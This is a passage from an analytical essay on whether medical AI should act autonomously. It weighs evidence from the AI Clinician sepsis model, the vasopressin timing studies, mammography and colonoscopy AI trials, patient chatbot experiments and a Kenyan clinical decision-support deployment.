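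Doctors who knew less about cancer had more to gain from Watson but were less able to spot its mistakes. Chen thought the system was most valuable at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists and belonged mostly to his company. Doctors there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their patients may well have received better treatment than general doctors would have chosen alone, but as of 2017 IBM had published no study of how Watson affected patients in Mongolia or anywhere else. A doctor still approved each treatment, but this gave patients little protection from Watson's mistakes.

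## The AI Clinician: an algorithm that chose sepsis doses

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. Doctors vary widely in how they use both. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs. The AI Clinician learned from what happened to patients after doctors had treated them, whereas Watson for Oncology learned which treatments a few specialists would choose.

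With a sepsis alert, the doctor still chooses the doses. The AI Clinician was an attempt to choose them by estimating which would give each patient the best chance of survival.

### Learning doses from records

Reinforcement learning is machine learning that looks for the series of decisions with the highest total reward. A program can learn chess this way by playing millions of games and losing many of them. Nobody can let a program experiment on patients with sepsis, so Komorowski's team used records of decisions that doctors had already made, a method called offline reinforcement learning.

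The records came from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. The team divided up to 72 hours of each patient's care into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The main terms of reinforcement learning then had these meanings:

| Term | Meaning in the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| State | One of 750 groups of patients with similar measurements during a step |
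| Action | One of 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses, including none |
| Reward | +100 if the patient survives for 90 days, −100 if the patient dies |
| Policy | A rule that gives one action for each state |

The researchers counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. From these counts, a computer calculated the value of every action:

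value of action a in state s = Σ (chance of moving to s′ after a) × (reward at s′ + 0.99 × value of s′).

The value of a state is the value of the action the policy takes there. The factor of 0.99 makes a reward count slightly less the later it comes. Suppose 70% of patients in a certain state recover after a large dose of fluid and 30% die. Ignoring the 0.99, the large dose has a value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40. After a small dose with a vasopressor, half recover and half move to a state with a value of 60. That action has a value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60, or 80, so it is the better choice even though fewer patients recover at once.

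The computer started with a random policy. It calculated its values, switched each state to its best action, and repeated these two steps until the policy stopped changing. The researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to avoid recommending treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

### The claimed result

The team built 500 versions of the system, chose one using data from Boston patients held back from training, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. On the scale from −100 to 100, the doctors' treatment scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician's policy 84.5. The policy would have given patients less fluid on average, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

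A rough conversion shows how large the claimed improvement was. In the Boston data, a patient's course averaged about 14 steps, according to Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics. If courses were about as long in the other hospitals, then

score ≈ 0.99¹⁴ × (100 − 200 × death rate).

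The doctors' score implies a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital, while the AI Clinician's score implies a rate of just over 1%. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, interprets the 2018 results as a smaller fall, from around 13% to around 5%. Even that would be an extraordinary gain from adjusting the doses of two existing treatments, in a disease where new treatments had failed for more than a decade.

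The news article *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. Each patient received only the doctor's treatment, so this figure must come from estimates of how patients would have fared under the system's choices.

### Evaluating a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have done under one policy from records of patients treated under another. The usual method, importance sampling, relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have recommended. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain it in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Each patient gets a weight, which is a product over all the steps of their treatment:

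weight = Π (chance that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (chance that doctors take it).

If the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, the numerator is 1 when the doctor took that action and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch therefore gives the patient a weight of zero.

Suppose the policy matches the doctor at 60% of steps, independently, and each patient's treatment has ten steps. The chance of matching throughout is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Of 10,000 patients, only about 60 would match at every step, and each would get a weight of (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165, to represent the rest. If 6 of the 60 died, the estimated death rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 20%. That interval includes both 8% and 16%, so the estimate could not distinguish a policy that halved a 16% death rate from one that left it unchanged. With 14 steps, only about 8 patients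 would match throughout.

A further problem is that real matches are not independent. A doctor and a policy are most likely to agree throughout a stay when it is short and the patient needs little treatment. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from the same Boston database, also with 750 states. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a weight above zero. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote the paper.

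The AI Clinician's evaluation softened the problem by assuming that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Patients with mismatches then stay in the calculation, but each mismatch shrinks their weight so much that they may hardly affect it. Researchers can measure how much information remains with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²).

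Sixty patients with equal statistical weights have an effective sample size of 60. If one patient's weight equaled that of the other 59 combined, the effective sample size would be about 4. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), an evaluation of reinforcement learning for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 94 from 44,894 patients. That is 0.2% of the patients, below the 10% minimum in a common rule of thumb.

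### Criticisms and replies

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed to a strange result in the original paper. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy avoided this problem because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

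The reply explains the no-drug result but also confirms that the method can give a dangerous policy a high score. A policy that uses more vasopressors will not select exactly the same healthy patients, but it may still select unusual ones, and the average doses do not show whether it does.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is even weaker evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern with their own policy, with one that chose doses at random, and with one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the results for the three policies were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear right. The survival comparison for Watson in Qingdao had a similar flaw.

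#### Severity that the records miss

Doctors respond to things that the 48 variables may not capture, such as mottled skin or how quickly a patient is getting worse. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same state according to their records. Doctors give 940 of them a high dose of vasopressor, and half of these die. The other 60 look better to the doctors and get none, and 6 of them die. The high dose has a value of 0 and withholding the drug has a value of 80, so the learned policy withholds it from everyone in that state. If 80% of the 940 would have died without the drug, following the policy would cause 282 more deaths.

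Gottesman and colleagues saw this kind of tendency in practice. Their learned policies often recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. They attribute this to a lack of data, since nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway.

Excluding rare actions does not solve the problem. In the invented example, doctors withheld the drug from 6% of patients, so withholding it would meet the requirement that an action occur at least five times. In the system's defence, Komorowski and colleagues say that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. But in the other 237, at least 95% of patients had been treated differently.

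They also report that when they simulated patients under the doctors' policy, their model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the observed 22.5%. This is a good check of the model's predictions under the old policy but, as with the pneumonia model, it does not test what would happen under a new one. Testing the system on a second set of hospitals does not remove the problem, because doctors there also give more treatment to patients who look worse.

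#### Time steps, rewards and states

Blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single four-hour step. Jeter and colleagues point out that if a doctor responds to a collapse with a vasopressor, the summary of that step may show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor. The algorithm could then learn to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them. Komorowski and colleagues agree that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it a compromise with the available data.

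Jeter and colleagues also objected that rewarding only survival ignores the immediate purpose of these drugs, restoring blood pressure. In their partial re-creation of the system, the policy recommended no treatment while one patient's blood pressure stayed too low for hours. Komorowski and colleagues reply that Jeter's group hand-picked this patient and used a different model, built from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They add that trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in deaths, and that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival.

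Survival is a convincing goal because patients want to survive. But a single reward after about 14 decisions makes it hard to tell which decisions mattered.

The recommendations can also depend on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting program. The resulting policies matched the first one on only about 26% of treatment choices. If there was one right dose in each case, most of these policies must have recommended the wrong one much of the time.

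### Tests at the bedside

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to be used as a medical device that sets patients' doses directly, and that it needed prospective testing before any clinical use. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the plan for a first test in two NHS trusts. The system would begin in shadow mode, calculating recommendations from live records without showing them to the doctors on duty. Doctors would see them in a second stage.

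Shadow mode can show whether the software works with live data, how often it disagrees with doctors and whether any of its advice looks dangerous. Because shadow mode changes nobody's treatment, it cannot show whether the advice is better than the doctors' choices. The second stage was meant to test whether doctors accepted the system and whether a larger trial was feasible.

A further study, *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the system in real time with 64 patients between February and June 2023. In June 2026 its status was still listed as unknown, and the entry had not changed since February 2023. Even if it took place as planned, an observational study of 64 patients would be far too small to measure an effect on deaths.

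Trials have tested a simpler version of the AI Clinician's general advice, which was to use less fluid and more vasopressor. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026) reviews two large randomised trials in which doctors started vasopressors before they finished giving fluids. These patients received less fluid and reached their target blood pressure sooner, but their survival rate was no higher.

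These trial results make a fall in deaths from 16% to 1%, or even from 13% to 5%, very hard to believe. They do not refute the AI Clinician, because it was meant to give different patients different doses. The review suggests that early vasopressors may help a subgroup whose blood vessels have relaxed severely.

### When to start vasopressin

The most careful recent attempt addresses a narrower decision, when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock, a condition in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine and sometimes add vasopressin. Guidelines suggest considering vasopressin if norepinephrine is not enough, but trials have not established when to start it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for the timing.

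They trained it on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The design avoids some of the AI Clinician's weaknesses. It uses one-hour steps, and the only choice is whether to start vasopressin. The reward combines survival in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, organ function and the dose of norepinephrine, so there is feedback at every step.

The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in the other hospitals, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug when patients were receiving less norepinephrine, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81; 95% confidence interval, 0.73 to 0.91).

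The adjustment could not account for the source of the infection or how soon doctors had dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess, because the records lacked both. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it raised the chance of following the rule and the chance of the outcome by a little over 45% each. Prompt control of the infection could plausibly affect survival that much, and attentive doctors might both drain an abscess and start vasopressin sooner.

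The researchers tested for hidden bias by checking whether vasopressin was associated with an outcome it should not affect, namely whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. They found no significant association, but the odds ratio was 1.17 (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.44), so the test was too imprecise to rule out a spurious association as strong as the one they reported for deaths.

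The result for kidneys is another reason for caution. Following the rule was associated with 53% lower odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's critical appraisal of the study, reports that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney function. Those trials did not test the rule's timing, and one found a possible benefit in less severe shock. Still, it would be surprising if better timing alone reduced the need for dialysis this much.

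The mortality result also depended on choices in the design. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave each part of the reward equal weight, or discounted later rewards more heavily. Doctors also treated few patients exactly as the rule would have. Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctor chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended.

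The study is a good reason to test earlier vasopressin in a trial. But as the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, it does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin is under way in the United States. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes how hospitals alternate between two guidelines, one starting vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the other at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and July 2026 as the planned end of the main data collection.

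This trial can show whether a lower threshold saves lives on average. If it does, the learned rule will look more plausible, but hospitals could get the same benefit by putting one fixed threshold in a guideline. To show that the rule is worth using, researchers would have to compare it with the best fixed threshold. Neither the vasopressin rule nor the AI Clinician appears to have guided treatment in a published randomised trial so far.

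### What choosing treatments directly still assumes

Reinforcement learning addresses the right question because, like prediction under intervention, it compares treatments. Both methods need records with no missing confounders and enough similar patients on each treatment. Neither the learned policy's score nor accurate predictions of outcomes under the doctors' policy can show that the records meet these conditions. The estimated benefit can therefore be wrong even when those predictions are accurate.

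The more a policy departs from what doctors do, the more it could help or harm patients, but the fewer old records match it and can be used to test it. A policy that nearly always agreed with doctors would match many records but change little. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for small improvements on existing practice and to evaluate only treatments that doctors have often used.

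This matters for autonomy because the information missing from the records is often available at the bedside. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a doctor who saw the advice to withhold vasopressors could notice that the patient looked much worse than the records showed, but a system that set the infusion pumps itself would withhold the drug.

A trial could concentrate on the cases where the records are least informative. When the vasopressin rule recommended starting the drug and the doctor was inclined to wait but thought either choice reasonable, the trial could assign the patient at random to start or wait. Patients for whom the rule and the doctor agreed would not need to be randomised, because the rule would not change their treatment. The trial would measure the effect of following the rule in disagreements where the doctor found either choice reasonable. It would not justify following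 the rule when a doctor had a firm reason to refuse, because it would not have included those patients.

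## How doctors and patients use AI advice

Putting a person in charge of an accurate system makes it safer only if that person can tell its good advice from its bad. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, lists mandatory human oversight as one of the most often proposed safeguards for medical AI. In experiments, doctors accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice, and members of the public benefit even less from an accurate model. Yet radiologists who read mammograms with AI find more cancers than those who read them without it.

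### Following wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

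| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists also rejected about one in five of the correct suggestions. If these rates apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced group rated about 62% of them correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. The suggestions were correct 70% of the time, so an inexperienced radiologist would have done better by accepting every one.

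This is good evidence of automation bias, but it does not show how large the effect is in a clinic, because the AI was fictitious, its invented errors were far more common than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. Experience may also protect doctors better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called 63% of those scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. But these percentages come from only 30 readings per group with the AI and 30 without it.

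Doctors can also be misled when an AI marks nothing. Ten breast-screening readers in the NHS examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study deliberately included many AI errors, so it too probably exaggerates the effect in practice. Still, a reader who takes an unmarked scan as an all-clear cannot catch the cancers that the AI misses.

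Training does not reliably prevent the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Other researchers found that identical wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether they attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

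### Loss of skill

Regular use of AI might also make doctors worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it.

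Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started to use such AI routinely. They counted only colonoscopies performed without it, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

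The study did not assign these patients at random, so the season or the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. For example, if doctors saved the AI for patients who seemed likelier to have adenomas, they would find fewer in the rest even if their skill had not changed. The difference remained after adjustment for recorded characteristics (odds ratio 0.69; 95% confidence interval, 0.53 to 0.89), but unrecorded ones could still account for some of it.

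A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
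| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well after losing access to the AI as they had before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skills may return once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on it, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen's trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. Much of the benefit in Repici's trial came from finding polyps of that size, and a loss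 of skill might also appear there.

Two other studies are mildly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, though improvement from practice may have hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on later measures of quality.

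Even if the Polish estimate is correct, patients whose doctors always have the AI may still be better off. The loss of skill would matter most when the software failed or missed something, which is when a hospital most needs the doctor as a safeguard.

### Breast screening with AI

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system that used AI in two ways. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, and the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. Together with the earlier analyses that Sánchez summarises, they come out like this:

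| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, which implies that roughly nine mammograms in ten had only one reader.

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the most informative outcome here because many are cancers that screening missed or that grew fast. The trial's main aim was to show that using fewer readers did not make them much more common, and the researchers decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result was within the researchers' limit,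 but the apparent fall could be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the interval cancers. If the AI had left the interval cancers at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%, because the radiologists found more cancers at screening. The AI group had about 74 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 60 or so may be cancers that doctors would otherwise have found later, when they were harder to treat, and some may be overdiagnoses, cancers that would never have troubled the woman.

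*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers found with AI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness is evidence against overdiagnosis, but many small cancers that have not spread grow slowly. The next round of screening should help to settle the question, because radiologists should find fewer cancers among the women in the AI group if the AI led to earlier diagnoses. None of the published analyses measured deaths.

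MASAI gave the AI some autonomy by letting it choose, without anyone's approval, whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. Elías-Cabot and colleagues gave their AI more autonomy in a study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. It classified about two thirds of the mammograms as normal without any human reading them, and two radiologists read the others with its help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists' workload fell by 64%, but that they called almost 15% more women back for further tests.

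Each mammogram in Córdoba also had an ordinary double reading, so the trial cannot compare what later happened to women under the two methods. The increase in detected cancers is also a net figure, so the AI may have cleared some women who had cancer while its marks helped radiologists find a larger number of cancers in other women.

The number of cancers such a system misses depends on the hospital's threshold and the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. If the AI cleared every mammogram below the top score, it would miss about 13% of those cancers with version 1.7 and 6.5% with the newer version. In MASAI, a single radiologist read those mammograms and could catch the cancers.

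### Patients and chatbots

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very good at naming a likely illness from a written description. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helps ordinary people. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten invented medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. About three quarters, chosen at random, could consult one of three models. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

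When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about as often as the control group.

Much of the accuracy disappeared during the conversation:

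| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant left important details out of the first message, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those 16. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

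Participants then lost about half of what remained. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct. Participants therefore chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or be more careful about the answer. All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, which could help if they ask better questions. Higher test scores alone would not show that they help, because models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about some of the same conditions for which participants scored below 20%. Tests with simulated participants did not predict the results for real people either.

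### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Clinicians know which symptoms matter, so they may get more out of a model than patients do. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if there is something to consider, and red for a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

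*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

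Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The physicians also judged errors from the notes, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial in which 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI tool, AI Consult. The analysis covered 9,347 of their patients. Experts rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not.

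After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw result because the share of patients seen with the AI varied widely between clinics. One clinic saw 1,088 patients with the AI and 401 without it, while another saw 90 with it and 585 without. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw totals are misleading, as they were in the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts. But the adjusted figure is uncertain too, because there were only 196 failures in all. The result is compatible with between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

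A modest benefit would be hard to see in this setting, because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway and two weeks is a short time. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri credits the tool with the discovery of a heart murmur in an infant who would otherwise have been sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Finding such a defect early might matter greatly to the child but would probably not change the trial's main outcome.

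The officers often disregarded good advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

These results do not establish that the software should have acted alone. Some red warnings required steps that only a person in the room could take, such as measuring missing vital signs. The panel also judged only visits where the tool had raised a red warning, so its figures do not show how often the tool gave no warning when something was wrong.

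### When the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments outside medicine that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the pair did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs often fell short in making decisions but showed more promise in creative work, according to MIT Sloan (2024). They were more likely to succeed when the people were better at the task than the AI.

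Simple arithmetic helps to explain that last finding. Suppose a doctor makes a judgement, sees the AI's advice and has the final say. Let B be the share of cases in which both would be right alone, A the share in which only the AI would be, and D the share in which only the doctor would be. Leaving aside cases that both get wrong,

accuracy of the pair = B + (good advice accepted × A) + (bad advice rejected × D).

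The AI alone would be right in B + A of cases. The pair is better than the AI only if the doctor's rescues outnumber the doctor's mistaken refusals:

bad advice rejected × D > good advice refused × A.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor in 80. Both are right in 75, only the AI in 15, and only the doctor in 5. A doctor who never accepts bad advice must still accept the AI's advice in more than two thirds of the cases where only the AI is right to beat the AI alone. If a better AI is right in 98 cases, only the AI might be right in 19 and only the doctor in 1. The same doctor must then accept the advice in about 95% of the cases where only the AI is right. As an AI improves, a doctor has fewer errors to catch and more chances to overrule it wrongly.

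People can do better if they learn where the AI is unreliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that much of the research leaves out this learning, and that experiments should let participants learn how to work with the AI and test what helps them do so. The objection is reasonable, though clinics do not always provide much feedback either. A radiologist may not learn for two years that a scan contained a cancer. At Penda, the share of visits with an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35% as officers learned to avoid what triggered the warnings, but they could have learned this without learning when the tool is wrong.

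Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check AI advice also matters. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, whereas checking a model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. That would explain why AI helps in screening and does less for open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested this directly.

### The argument that a human check lowers accuracy

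The strongest argument for autonomy is that requiring a doctor's approval harms patients if doctors who can overrule the AI make more mistakes than the AI would alone. Some results support this argument. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% with ordinary resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Bean and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

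These experiments are good evidence that doctors waste accurate advice, but much weaker evidence about what would happen without the doctors, partly because someone had already done much of a doctor's work before the model began. A written case contains the relevant symptoms, test results and history, and leaves out most irrelevant details. The Oxford study shows how much worse a model can do when it has to get this information from a patient. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a test with simulated psychiatric patients, the best of 12 language models scored higher than human experts on the appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96) but lower on interviewing (3.72 against 4.25).

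Studies also tend to leave out patients whose records are wrong or whose illness nobody can name, because researchers need cases with an agreed answer. An autonomous system would have to treat those patients or recognise that it should not. The choice of cases can also make doctors seem worse at checking AI advice than they are. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw wrong suggestions 30% of the time, far more often than they would in practice.

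Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor rejects all of its bad advice but also half of its good advice, together they are right in 87.5 cases. The doctor corrects 5 of the AI's errors but introduces 7.5 new ones. Patients are worse off with this check if all the errors are equally harmful, but better off if the 5 corrected errors would have done twice as much harm as the new ones, for example by sending home someone with a bleed in the brain.

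In some tasks, people clearly raise accuracy. In the MASAI trial, the AI gave about one mammogram in ten its top score, but radiologists called back only 2.2% of the women in the AI group, according to the interim analysis. If the AI had called back every woman with the top score, roughly four or five times as many women would have had further tests, nearly all of them without cancer. A stricter threshold would call back fewer women but miss more cancers.

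A hospital can let an AI decide some cases alone and leave the rest to doctors. In Córdoba, the AI acted alone on the mammograms least likely to show cancer, and radiologists judged the others. This arrangement saves the most work where radiologists have least to add, and its main risk is a cancer in a mammogram that nobody looked at. To measure that risk, researchers would have to randomly assign women to this system or to one in which a radiologist reads every mammogram with the same AI, then count interval cancers in both groups. MASAI did not include a group whose mammograms the AI cleared alone, and the Córdoba trial did not follow separate groups of women.

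## Systems allowed to act: insulin pumps and eye screening

Some medical devices already act autonomously. Automated insulin pumps change a person's dose every few minutes, and eye-screening software tells people with diabetes whether they need to see a specialist. The pumps were allowed to do this on the evidence of randomised trials of the whole device, whereas the doses learned by the AI Clinician were never tested in such trials. The eye software was allowed to act mainly on the evidence of a study of its accuracy, so it is harder to reconcile with the view that accuracy is not enough.

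### How a closed loop doses insulin

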